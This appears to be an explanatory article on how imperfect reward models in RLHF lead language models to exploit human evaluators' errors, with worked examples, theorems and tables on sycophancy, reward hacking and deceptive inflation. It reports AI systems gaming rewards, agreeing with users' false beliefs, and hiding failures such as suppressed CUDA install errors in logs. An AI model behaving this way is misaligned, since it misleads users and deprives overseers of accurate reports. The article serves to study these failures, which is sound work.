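# How imperfect reward models lead RLHF-trained language models to exploit errors in human judgement

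## Correct answers, human ratings and training rewards

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. People compare or rate responses, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the language model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Developers use RLHF when a computer can't check for what they want with a rule, such as whether an answer is helpful or a summary is faithful. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the method to preference-based reinforcement learning, a field that began in 2011. RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. It is now one stage of a longer training process, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) places between instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer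 questions, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can verify.

RLHF's inventors noticed early that a model trained on human approval may get better at winning approval without getting better at the task. The reward model's score is a proxy for human judgement, which is itself a proxy for something else, such as whether an answer is correct. People make mistakes when they judge answers, and some of those mistakes are predictable, so a model can learn to exploit them.

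### From comparisons to a trained model

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave RLHF its modern form, in experiments with simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one, usually within five seconds. A neural network learned a reward function from their choices, and an agent trained on that function. The experiments used a learned reward because reinforcement learning can take thousands of hours of experience, and paying people to judge all of it would be too expensive. People judged less than 1% of what the agent did.

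InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its text-continuation model GPT-3, shows the same procedure at work on language. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors as labellers. The labellers first wrote examples of good responses, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. They then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The reward model was itself a language model, altered so that it put out a single number instead of text. Its training raised the number for the response a labeller preferred, relative to the number for the other response. (The Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two such numbers into a probability of preference.)

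In the last stage, the language model is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions. It writes a response to a prompt, and the reward model scores the response. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusts the policy so that responses with better-than-expected scores become more likely. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on about 31,000 prompts without any human labels, so the labellers influenced the policy at this stage only through the reward model.

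PPO does not usually maximise the reward model's score alone. In Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the reward for a response y to a prompt x was

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives the response, π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives it, and β is a number the developers choose. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the starting model; hence the name "KL penalty". If training has made a response ten times as likely as it was at the start, the deduction is about 2.3β.

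Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy from collapsing onto one type of response, and it keeps responses close to those the reward model was trained on. On the second point, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that a policy that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. The penalty limits how far the policy moves but contains no information about which responses are right.

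### Three rewards and two errors

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three rewards that discussions of RLHF often run together.

The oracle reward, R*, measures what the developer wants. For a program, it might measure whether the program passes a thorough set of tests, and for a question about a long text, whether the answer matches the one that careful readers reached without a time limit. An oracle covers only the aim it encodes, so a reward for correct final answers ignores the quality of the explanations. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) counts both omitted requirements and wrongly assessed ones as errors of a reward. By that standard, very few rewards are oracles for everything a user might want.

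The human rating, R-human, is the judgement that real evaluators give, usually in a few minutes. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) list reasons why it differs from the oracle: limited time, lapses in attention, and payment per item, which gives evaluators a motive to cut corners. They also cite a study by Saunders and colleagues in which evaluators had no time limit but still missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries.

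The training reward, R-train, is the automatic score used to train the policy. It is usually a reward model's output, but it can also come from something hand-built, such as a couple of simple tests for a program.

Two differences follow:

evaluator error = R-human − R*

modelling error = R-train − R-human

The evaluator error and the modelling error add up to the difference between the training reward and the oracle reward. A reward model's scores have no natural zero, so this subtraction makes sense only on a common scale, such as 1 for right or approved and 0 for wrong or rejected. Suppose a policy gives a wrong answer in a confident tone. The oracle reward is 0. A hurried evaluator approves the answer, so the human rating is 1, and the reward model scores it 0.9. The evaluator error is +1 and the modelling error is −0.1. A reward model that imitated the evaluator perfectly would score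 the answer 1, which is further from the oracle reward.

"Imperfect reward" can mean two different faults. A reward model may predict its raters' judgements poorly, or it may predict them well and reproduce the raters' errors. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a single "proxy gap" between the true objective and the training reward. This is enough to describe what optimisation does to a faulty reward, but it doesn't identify the source of the fault, on which the remedy depends.

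Stiennon and colleagues found both faults when training models to summarise Reddit posts. To test the reward model, they had labellers improve summaries with small edits. When the edits also made the summary shorter, other human evaluators preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. The reward model favoured longer summaries more than the evaluators did, which is modelling error. More data and larger models reduce this kind of error, but slowly. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy in predicting labellers' choices by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8.

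Evaluator error had appeared in an earlier project that Stiennon and colleagues built on, where labellers rated the model's summaries highly but the researchers thought them fairly poor. More comparisons from the same labellers would not have fixed this. Stiennon and colleagues instead gave their labellers detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback, until they agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. The researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, so their judgement was itself an imprecise standard.

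The usual test of a reward model measures how well it predicts labellers' preferences, so it can't detect errors in those preferences. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on the preferences of some labellers, and the models predicted the preferences of other labellers with 69.6% accuracy. Labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the models had little room to improve on this test. But if all the labellers overrated confident prose, a reward model that did the same would have scored higher for it.

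### Reward hacking that people see, and reward hacking that deceives them

Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy exploits errors in its training reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, where optimising an imperfect reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) requires the optimised policy to do worse on the true reward than a base policy, such as the model before training. This excludes cases where the training reward rises but correctness stays the same, which are important for RLHF. Wen and colleagues use a wider definition that is more useful for RLHF, in which reward hacking means raising the training reward while the oracle reward stays the same or falls.

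Training on an imperfect reward often produces output that readers can easily see is bad. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a model to summarise news articles using ROUGE as the reward, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. The model scored 39.08, compared with 35.49 for a model trained only to imitate reference summaries, but human ratings of readability were lower, at 4.18 out of 10 compared with 6.76. One of its summaries, of a motor-racing report, ended with "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." That summary still scored 50.00 on word overlap, while the imitating model's summary of the same article scored 41.58. Training on a mixture of imitation and the ROUGE reward raised readability to 7.04.

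ROUGE does not use human ratings, but a learned reward can fail in the same visible way. When Stiennon and colleagues optimised heavily against an early version of their reward model, its predictions eventually ran opposite to the labellers' preferences, though the labellers could still recognise a bad summary.

In a contrasting case from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), evaluators watched video of a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it, and the evaluators approved. This could happen even if the reward model predicted the evaluators' judgements correctly, because the evaluators could not judge depth from the video. OpenAI therefore added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to estimate. OpenAI acknowledged in the same announcement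 that the algorithm is only as good as the evaluator's intuition about what looks correct.

Wen and colleagues argue that this deceptive output is more dangerous, because people can reject a bad response only if they recognise it as bad. They also expect it to be harder to produce. During training the policy receives R-train and never R-human, so it can fool people only through a weakness that the reward model and the evaluators share. However, a reward model that learned from the evaluators' approvals is likely to share their weaknesses. The policy does not need to represent the evaluators or plan to trick them. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that favouring high-scoring outputs can be enough to make a once-rare error common. "Deceive" here describes the effect on the evaluator and does not imply that the model intends it.

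### Measuring the change

Testing whether training has had this effect requires the oracle reward and the human rating for the same outputs, both before and after training. Wen and colleagues collected these data for reading questions and programs, and report four measures. The table uses invented numbers for 100 outputs from a model before RLHF and 100 after it, with 50 correct each time. Before training, evaluators approve 40 of the correct outputs and 20 of the incorrect ones. After training, they approve 42 correct outputs and 33 incorrect ones.

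| Measure | Definition | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Share of outputs that are right by the oracle reward | 50% | 50% |
| Approval | Share of outputs that evaluators judge to be right | 60% | 75% |
| Evaluation error rate | Share of outputs that evaluators judge wrongly, in either direction | 30% | 41% |
| False positive rate | Among wrong outputs, the share that evaluators judge to be right | 40% | 66% |

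A developer who looked only at approval would report an improvement of 15 percentage points, 13 of which come from wrong answers. Approval minus correctness gives the average evaluator error, which rose from 10 points to 25. This average understates how often evaluators make mistakes, because right answers that they reject offset wrong answers that they approve. The evaluation error rate adds the two kinds of mistake together. It rose from 30% of all answers before training (10% right but rejected, 20% wrong but approved) to 41% after it (8% and 33%).

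The evaluators became worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Their approval of wrong answers rose from 40% to 66%, while their approval of correct answers rose only from 80% to 84%. The gap between the two rates, which makes an evaluator's approval informative, shrank from 40 points to 18. The false positive rate alone would not show this, because it would also rise if evaluators had simply become more lenient.

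The results in the table could have several causes. Errors in the training reward may have steered the policy towards answers that look right. But reinforcement learning might also make a model's writing more fluent or consistent under almost any reward, which would make its wrong answers more persuasive. Or the wrong answers after training may fall on harder questions, where mistakes are harder to spot. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate these explanations. Separating them requires a second model trained from the same starting point with the same procedure, but with R* as its reward.

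In 2017, Christiano and colleagues compared training on human feedback with training on the true reward, on tasks where a simulator could supply it. On some tasks the agent did better with human feedback, perhaps because people's choices gave it more guidance along the way. For language models, the comparison has to measure evaluators' errors as well as task performance. If evaluators' false positive rate rises from 40% to 66% under a reward model, repeating the training with an oracle in place of the reward model would help show how much of that rise comes from the reward's imperfection.

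## How evaluators' errors enter the reward model

A reward model learns its labellers' mistakes along with their good judgements, because nothing in the data distinguishes the two. Random mistakes, such as clicking the wrong button, mostly cancel out over thousands of comparisons because they are as likely to favour one kind of answer as another. A labeller who trusts confident prose makes errors that consistently favour confident answers. These do not cancel out, so they usually affect the reward model more.

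### What evaluators get wrong

Checking whether an answer is true takes longer than noticing whether it is well written. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether people's ratings reflect truth or writing quality. One group of crowdworkers marked specific errors in 900 texts, most of them written by language models, and another gave the same texts an overall score out of five. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most, while factual errors and misstatements of the prompt lowered it much less.

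In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. They checked a sample of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive answers. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer in the cautious answers. Assertiveness correlated with the overall score at 0.68. This could be because better answers tend to be more assertive, so the comparison with the researchers' own checks is stronger evidence, even though the checkers knew the hypothesis.

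Style can also outweigh errors in technical answers. Hosking and colleagues cite a study in which Kabir and colleagues found that people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir and colleagues attribute the preference to ChatGPT's wordy, chatty style.

The evidence on time pressure is less direct. Wen and colleagues gave evaluators three to ten minutes per item, but their main comparison, between models before and after RLHF, doesn't show how much a longer limit would have helped. More time probably wouldn't remove the problem, since Saunders and colleagues' evaluators missed a lot without a limit.

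People who evaluate programs can run them, but testing only a couple of inputs can easily miss a fault. If a program fails on 10% of inputs, two inputs chosen at random will miss the fault 81% of the time, and even twenty will miss it 12% of the time. Real faults often show up only on unusual inputs, which a hurried tester is less likely to try.

Labellers also favour certain styles and formats. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset that developers often use to train reward models. When only one of two responses contained a list or similar structure, labellers chose it 65.5% of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4%. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a consistent but modest preference for longer responses, and concluded that length alone could not predict which response people would choose.

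A longer answer may contain more useful information, so a preference for length is not always a mistake. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses school mathematics problems to test whether reward models respond to length itself. The researchers had a model pad correct answers from an average of 171 words to 477, which leaves them just as correct. By this test, a reward model is biased if the padding changes the score it gives or leads it to prefer a wrong answer.

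The evidence that people prefer agreeable answers is mixed. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a finding by Sharma and colleagues that agreement with the user's beliefs is among the best predictors of which response people prefer. But when Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote responses to make them more flattering, people chose the flattering version only about half the time. People may see through effusive praise more easily than agreement with a mistaken belief.

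The same experiment shows how a reward model can exaggerate a pattern in its labels. The researchers rewrote responses to add length, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness while keeping the rest as similar as they could. Averaged over the five features, the additions had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices, so people slightly disliked them, but +0.36 with a reward model's choices. One likely explanation is that structured answers in the training data were often better in other ways too, and the reward model learned to score structure itself more highly as a result. This is a modelling error, but it starts from a real pattern in what labellers chose.

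### Fitting rewards to choices

The Bradley–Terry model connects people's choices to rewards. It sets the probability that a labeller prefers response y to response y′ at

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′)))

where r is the reward. This is a logistic function of the difference between the two rewards. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the labellers' recorded choices as probable as possible.

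Suppose that many labellers compare the same two responses and a share p of them prefer the first. The best fit reproduces that share, so the difference in reward, or gap, is

r(y) − r(y′) = ln [p / (1 − p)]

If 90% of evaluators prefer a true answer to a false one, the reward gap is ln 9, or 2.20. If 20% of the labels are then flipped at random, the true answer keeps 80% of its original votes and gains 20% of the votes for the false one, which leaves it with 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. The gap shrinks to 1.05, but the true answer still has the higher reward. Random flips can't reverse the order unless they affect more than half the labels.

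Systematic errors can reverse the reward gap between a true and a false answer. If 80% of labellers prefer the false answer because it agrees with the user, its estimated reward is higher than the true answer's by ln 4, or 1.39. Collecting more labels makes this estimate more precise but does not correct the error.

Taking the majority vote of several labellers on each pair reduces random errors but worsens systematic ones. The table shows the effect for three labellers who choose independently.

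| Labels | Share for the true answer | Reward of true answer minus reward of false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate labellers | 90% | +2.20 |
| The same labels, 20% flipped at random | 74% | +1.05 |
| Flipped labels, majority of three | 83% | +1.60 |
| Labellers who favour agreement | 20% | −1.39 |
| Labellers who favour agreement, majority of three | 10% | −2.15 |

In practice, most response pairs receive a single label, and the reward model generalises across similar pairs, so random errors on different pairs tend to offset each other. But evaluators' shared preference for agreement recurs across pairs, so the reward model can learn it as a general rule.

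### Random errors and weak audits

Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tested whether people notice when someone misreports their choice and, separately, how wrong labels affect a reward model. In the first experiment, 50 crowdworkers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses. After four of the comparisons, the next page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had selected and asked them to justify the choice. They failed to point out the switch in 91% of the 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 pointed out none of the four.

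Some of them defended an answer they had rejected. In 21% of cases the justification drew on the content of the substituted response. In another 34.5% it fitted the response they had originally chosen, which they may have partly remembered. Most of the other justifications were too vague to trace to either response. The switch came after the choice and did not change the recorded label, so the experiment gives little reason to think the original choices were wrong. But it suggests that asking labellers to explain their choices is a poor way to catch wrongly recorded labels.

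For the second experiment, Wu trained reward models on about 160,000 comparisons from a public dataset, after swapping the preferred and rejected responses in a random share of them. The average reward gap between preferred and rejected responses halved when 16.3% of the labels were wrong in a model with 86 million parameters, and when 32.6% were wrong in a model with 2 billion. But accuracy in predicting unaltered test labels fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, and by 4.5 points with 30% swapped.

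Under the Bradley–Terry model, flipping 20% of labels roughly halves the reward gap between two responses when 90% of people prefer the same one. The sign of the gap stays the same, and accuracy depends only on the sign, so a developer who checked only accuracy could overlook a large loss of signal.

Wu then used the reward models for best-of-N selection, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. The test covered 200 prompts with up to 64 responses each, and a reward model trained on unaltered labels graded the selected responses. The more labels Wu had swapped, the less selection improved the grade. With 50% of the labels swapped, they carry no information, and selection did no better than picking at random. The corrupted reward models' own scores still rose with N, because the highest score tends to rise as more responses are drawn under almost any reward. Someone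 watching only those scores would therefore see steady progress. Because the grader was also a learned reward model, the experiment measures lost agreement with the original labels, not whether the selected answers were true.

The main test swapped labels at random, so its results are better evidence about weak auditing than about a bias in any particular direction. Wu also tested swaps on pairs chosen by their reward gap. Swapping labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps almost destroyed the signal, while swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left it largely intact. People are also most likely to rely on style when a comparison is close, although this test did not push the labels towards any style.

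Random errors may also do more than weaken the signal. The correlation between a response's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 when 30% were wrong. Random swaps weaken every preference in the labels, including any preference for length, so the labels themselves do not explain the rise. The reward model may rely more on easy features, such as length, when harder ones become less informative.

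### Labellers who favour agreement

Labellers' preferences usually vary between pairs of answers. They may prefer a tactful false answer to a blunt correction, but prefer a clear correction to an absurd false answer. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when such a mixture of preferences produces a reward that favours agreement.

They consider a prompt in which the user expresses a false belief, and divide the possible responses into those that agree with it and those that correct it. A mixed pair has one response of each kind. Their bias statistic for the prompt x is

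B(x) = average over mixed pairs of ln [P / (1 − P)]

where P is the probability that labellers prefer the agreeing response in that pair. The average weights responses by how likely the starting model is to write them.

Theorem 4 concerns the reward tilt, the average reward of agreeing responses minus the average reward of correcting ones. If the labellers' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the tilt is positive exactly when B(x) is positive. With unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, the fitted rewards reproduce every P, so each logarithm in the formula equals the reward difference for that pair. Averaging those differences gives the tilt, so B(x) equals the tilt. Shapira and colleagues also prove that the sign of the tilt sets the direction in which light optimisation moves the policy.

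It is tempting to assume that the tilt must be positive if labellers prefer agreement in most mixed pairs. But the statistic averages log-odds, and a few lopsided defeats can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose that 90% of agreeing responses are tactful, and labellers prefer each of them to a correction 60% of the time. The other 10% are absurd, and labellers prefer them only 1% of the time. Overall, labellers choose the agreeing response 54% of the time. The bias statistic is

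0.9 × ln (0.6 / 0.4) + 0.1 × ln (0.01 / 0.99) = 0.36 − 0.46 ≈ −0.09

so the average reward favours correction. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen however strongly labellers favour agreement on average, short of 100%. It would be wrong to take much comfort from the example, though. The tactful false answers still have higher rewards than the corrections, and only the absurd ones pull the average down.

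Real choices may not fit the Bradley–Terry model at all. It requires consistency across pairs: the log-odds of preferring A to B and of preferring B to C must add up to the log-odds of preferring A to C. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four responses that breaks this rule, in which B(x) is 0.32 but the fitted reward still slightly favours correction. Theorem 5 limits how far the two can diverge:

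tilt ≥ B(x) − ε / [δ(1 − δ)]

Here ε is the reward model's average error in predicting P for mixed pairs, and all true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. For instance, if the average error is 2 percentage points and the probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, any B(x) above 0.22 guarantees a positive tilt, so a uniform 56% preference for agreement would be enough. The guarantee weakens when some preferences are nearly unanimous, because δ is then close to zero.

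The theorems take labellers' bias as given. Shapira and colleagues suggest two sources for it. A labeller may find an answer that agrees with the user kinder or more supportive without sharing the user's belief, or may share the belief and think the answer is right. They conjecture that the second source is strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, because someone who writes a misconception into a prompt probably believes it. If so, training on ratings from independent labellers should produce a less sycophantic reward model, but they did not test this.

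The conjecture matters because public comparison sites collect prompts and votes from the same users. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's comparison site, notes that some users may not read both answers carefully and may judge by length, tone or formatting. It does not measure how often this happens.

### Evaluators who cannot see everything

Even a careful, unbiased evaluator can misjudge work they don't see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses evaluators who see only part of what an AI system did, for example through a log file. In the paper's model, the evaluator considers what might have produced the log and judges it by the average value of those possibilities, weighted by how likely each one seems. A reward model that fits these judgements perfectly learns how good the work looks to the evaluator, so any error in its rewards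 comes from the evaluator.

One of their examples is an agent that installs graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards. The agent can add a command that suppresses error messages. Installing the drivers earns 1 point and installing CUDA earns another 10. A failed attempt at CUDA loses 5 points, and hiding the failure loses a further r points. In the table, r is 1, the drivers always install successfully, and an evaluator who sees no mention of CUDA thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent hid a failure.

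| What happened with CUDA | What the log shows about CUDA | True value | Evaluator's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed | Success | 11 | 11 |
| Failed, error visible | Error | −4 | −4 |
| Failed, error hidden | Nothing | −5 | −2 |
| Not attempted | Nothing | 1 | −2 |

A hidden failure is worse than a visible one but looks better to the evaluator. If installation succeeds 80% of the time, an agent that leaves errors visible earns 8.0 points on average and an agent that hides them earns 7.8. The evaluator estimates that the second agent earns 8.4, so RLHF selects it. Lang and colleagues show that hiding errors looks better whenever the evaluator's suspicion is below 5/(5 + r), which is 83% in this example.

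In deceptive inflation, the selected policy leads the evaluator to overestimate it more, on average, than the evaluator overestimates the truly best policy. This makes the selected policy look better.

A more suspicious evaluator creates a different problem. Suppose that suspicion rises to 90% and that the installation succeeds only 30% of the time. Installing the drivers and stopping is now the best policy, worth 1 point, but the evaluator suspects a hidden failure and values the resulting log at −4.4. Attempting the installation with errors visible is worth only 0.5 points on average, and the evaluator values it correctly. RLHF therefore selects the attempt, because the evaluator values it more highly. Lang and colleagues use the term overjustification for this kind of policy, which the evaluator underestimates less than the best policy but whose true performance is lower.

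By their Theorem 4.5, if the same events always produce the same observations, at least one of these failures must occur when optimising appearances leads to the wrong policy. This is because a policy's apparent value minus its true value equals the evaluator's average overestimation minus the average underestimation. Moving from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises the apparent value and lowers the true value, so the difference grows, which requires overestimation to rise, underestimation to fall, or both.

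Lang and colleagues also find that a learner that knew exactly what the evaluators saw and believed could sometimes infer the true values, but not in the CUDA example. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the learner can't tell from the evaluator's choices how the two cases differ in value. In four small simulations based on the researchers' examples, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy. A version that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found it in three, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck.

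## How optimisation enlarges the reward's errors

A reward model that favours agreement affects a policy only through training, which makes agreeing responses more common. The size of the increase depends on how much higher the reward model scores agreeing responses than others, how hard the developers optimise, and how often the starting model already agrees.

### Reweighting the starting model

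Suppose that training could set the probability of each response to a prompt x directly. RLHF with a KL penalty would then look for the policy π that maximises

average of r(x, y) under π − (1/β) × KL(π, π₀)

where π₀ is the starting model. Here β measures optimisation pressure: the larger it is, the less the policy pays for moving away from the starting model. (In Stiennon and colleagues' formula, β is the price itself, so the two are reciprocals.) The best policy is

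π_β(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × e^(β r(x, y)) / Z

Optimisation multiplies each response's original probability by a weight that grows exponentially with its reward, then divides by Z, the average weight over the starting model's responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Shapira and colleagues prove this by rewriting the objective as (1/β) × [ln Z − KL(π, π_β)]. Only the KL term depends on π, and it reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π_β.

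The formula is much older than RLHF. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to work in control theory by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, and notes that language model researchers largely rediscovered it. Under the formula, doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, so the size of a reward gap matters as well as its direction. A response that the starting model would never give keeps zero probability, so in this idealised picture optimisation can make existing mistakes more common but cannot create new ones.

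The effect on any particular trait follows from the weights. Let g be 1 if a response agrees with the user's false claim and 0 if it corrects it. By Shapira and colleagues' Theorem 1,

average of g after − average of g before = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

with the covariance taken over the starting model's responses. Agreement becomes more common exactly when agreeing responses tend to carry more weight. The same holds for confidence, length or any other trait that goes with high reward, including traits that no one thought to measure.

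For a trait that a response either has or lacks, the formula becomes

change in p = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the trait's original share, m₁ is the average weight of responses with the trait, and m₀ is the average weight of those without it. Put in terms of odds, optimisation multiplies the original odds of the trait by m₁/m₀.

Suppose the starting model agrees with a false claim 30% of the time, and every agreeing response has a reward ln 4 higher than every correcting one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this gap results when labellers prefer agreement 80% of the time. Optimising at β = 1 multiplies the odds of agreement by four, from 3:7 to 12:7, so the model agrees 63% of the time. At β = 2, the odds are multiplied by sixteen, and agreement rises to 87%. Optimising against an oracle that favours correction by the same margin would lower agreement instead.

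| Agreement at the start | Reward favours | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Agreement, by ln 4 | 63% | 87% | 99% |
| 30% | Correction, by ln 4 | 10% | 3% | 0.2% |
| 1% | Agreement, by ln 4 | 4% | 14% | 72% |

The policy can end up more biased than the labellers. If the starting model agreed half the time, the trained policy would agree 80% of the time at β = 1, as often as the labellers chose agreement, and 94% of the time at β = 2.

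A starting model that almost always gives the right answer changes little under light optimisation, because p(1 − p) is close to zero. Shapira and colleagues note that this largely protects a model that is confident in its knowledge. The last row of the table shows that the protection weakens as β rises.

When rewards vary within each group, strong optimisation can also move the policy in the opposite direction from light optimisation. In the previous section's example of tactful and absurd false answers, the average reward slightly favoured correction. But exponential weights depend mostly on the highest rewards in each group, and the tactful false answers score highest. If the starting model agrees 30% of the time, agreement falls very slightly while β is below about 0.1, then rises to 37% at β = 1 and 66% at β = 4 as tactful agreement replaces absurd agreement. Shapira and colleagues construct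 the reverse case, in which the reward favours agreement on average but strong optimisation favours correction because a few corrections score very highly.

### Choosing the best of several responses

Best-of-N selection optimises against a reward without any training. Shapira and colleagues' Theorem 3 gives its effect on a trait g. Let U be the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher than a given response. Then, if there are no ties,

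average of g after − average of g before = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

In best-of-N sampling, a response wins when none of the other N − 1 draws scores higher. If U is the probability that a single draw scores no higher than the response, this happens with probability U^(N−1). This formula describes best-of-N exactly, whereas the exponential formula describes what a training algorithm would reach under ideal conditions.

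Best-of-n sampling picks the highest-scoring of n responses, so only their ranking matters, and a consistent reward gap of 0.01 has the same effect as a gap of ln 4. Suppose the starting model agrees with a user's mistake 30% of the time, and every agreeing response outscores every correcting one. Best-of-4 then gives a correction only when all four responses are corrections, which happens 0.7⁴ = 24% of the time. The selected response therefore agrees 76% of the time, and with eight responses to choose from, it agrees 94% of the time.

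The two kinds of optimisation are closely related. In the numerical examples of *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024), best-of-N comes close to the highest win rate over the starting model that any policy could achieve at the same KL divergence. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) use the standard formula for that divergence, ln N − (N − 1)/N. The formula gives 0.64 for best-of-4 and about 8 for best-of-8,192, the largest N they tried.

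On the same scale, turning a model that agrees 30% of the time into one that always agrees requires a KL divergence of only ln(1/0.3), or about 1.2. Starting from 1% agreement, it requires about 4.6. A KL penalty loose enough to allow large improvements elsewhere may therefore easily allow complete sycophancy too.

### Reward tilt in public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often three public reward models favour agreement. The models had about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and all were trained on human comparisons. The prompts came from a sycophancy benchmark by Sharma and colleagues, built largely on sets of factual questions. In some prompts, the user suggested a wrong answer ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure"). In others, the user challenged the assistant's first answer by asking whether it was sure.

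For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and compared their average rewards. Agreement had the higher average on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer, and it was similar for all three reward models, so the larger ones were no better. On most prompts the reward favoured correction, so optimisation should make the policy more truthful on those prompts.

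The researchers tested this prediction with best-of-N sampling. They divided the prompts by the sign of the tilt, sampled N new responses to each prompt from a different model, and selected the highest-scoring one. As N grew, agreement rose on the prompts where the tilt favoured agreement and fell on the others. They also found that this model was more sycophantic after PPO training than before. That fits the theory, but the comparison covers only one pair of models, and the reward tilt is only one of several possible causes.

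The 30–40% figure is less certain than the direction of the effect. To get enough responses of both kinds, the researchers instructed the generating model either to support the user's stance without acknowledging that it could be wrong, or to put factual accuracy first. These instructions probably changed the tone too. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model may have favoured encouraging or assertive writing instead of agreement itself, and they did not control for length. The theorems concern the responses the model would ordinarily give, and the instructed responses may differ from these. Some prompts are also odd tests of truthfulness. In one, the user asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue.

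The theory simplifies by assuming a reward model fitted to unlimited data and a policy that can adjust its responses to each prompt independently. A real policy has limited capacity and shares its parameters across prompts, so training on one prompt also changes its answers to others. PPO also stops long before it reaches the exact solution. Shapira and colleagues accept that these departures could alter the predicted changes. The formulas are therefore more reliable for the direction in which a reward pushes the policy than for how far the policy will move.

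### When exploitation carries over to people

Optimisation raises the training reward, which is the sum of the oracle reward, the evaluator error and the modelling error. An increase in any of the three raises the training reward equally. If a wrong response scores well because of evaluator error, evaluators will approve of it too, so approval rises with the training reward. But evaluators will see that a response is bad if it scores well only because of modelling error, so in that case approval falls as the training reward rises.

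A reward model that predicts people's judgements better can produce a policy that misleads them more. Suppose a starting model's responses are 60% correct, 20% wrong but persuasive, and 20% clumsily and obviously wrong. Evaluators approve 80% of the correct responses, 90% of the persuasive errors and 10% of the clumsy errors. One reward model matches the evaluators' preferences, and optimising against it multiplies the shares of correct responses, persuasive errors and clumsy errors by relative weights of 2, 4 and 1. Another reward model mistakenly overrates clumsy errors, perhaps because they are long, and its weights are 2, 1 and 4.

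| | Before optimisation | Faithful reward model | Faulty reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60% | 55% | 55% |
| Wrong but persuasive | 20% | 36% | 9% |
| Wrong and clumsy | 20% | 9% | 36% |
| Approval | 68% | 77% | 55% |
| False positive rate | 50% | 74% | 26% |

Correctness falls by the same amount in both cases, but approval drops by 13 points with the faulty reward model and rises by 9 points with the faithful one. The developer would probably look for a problem in the first case and release the model in the second.

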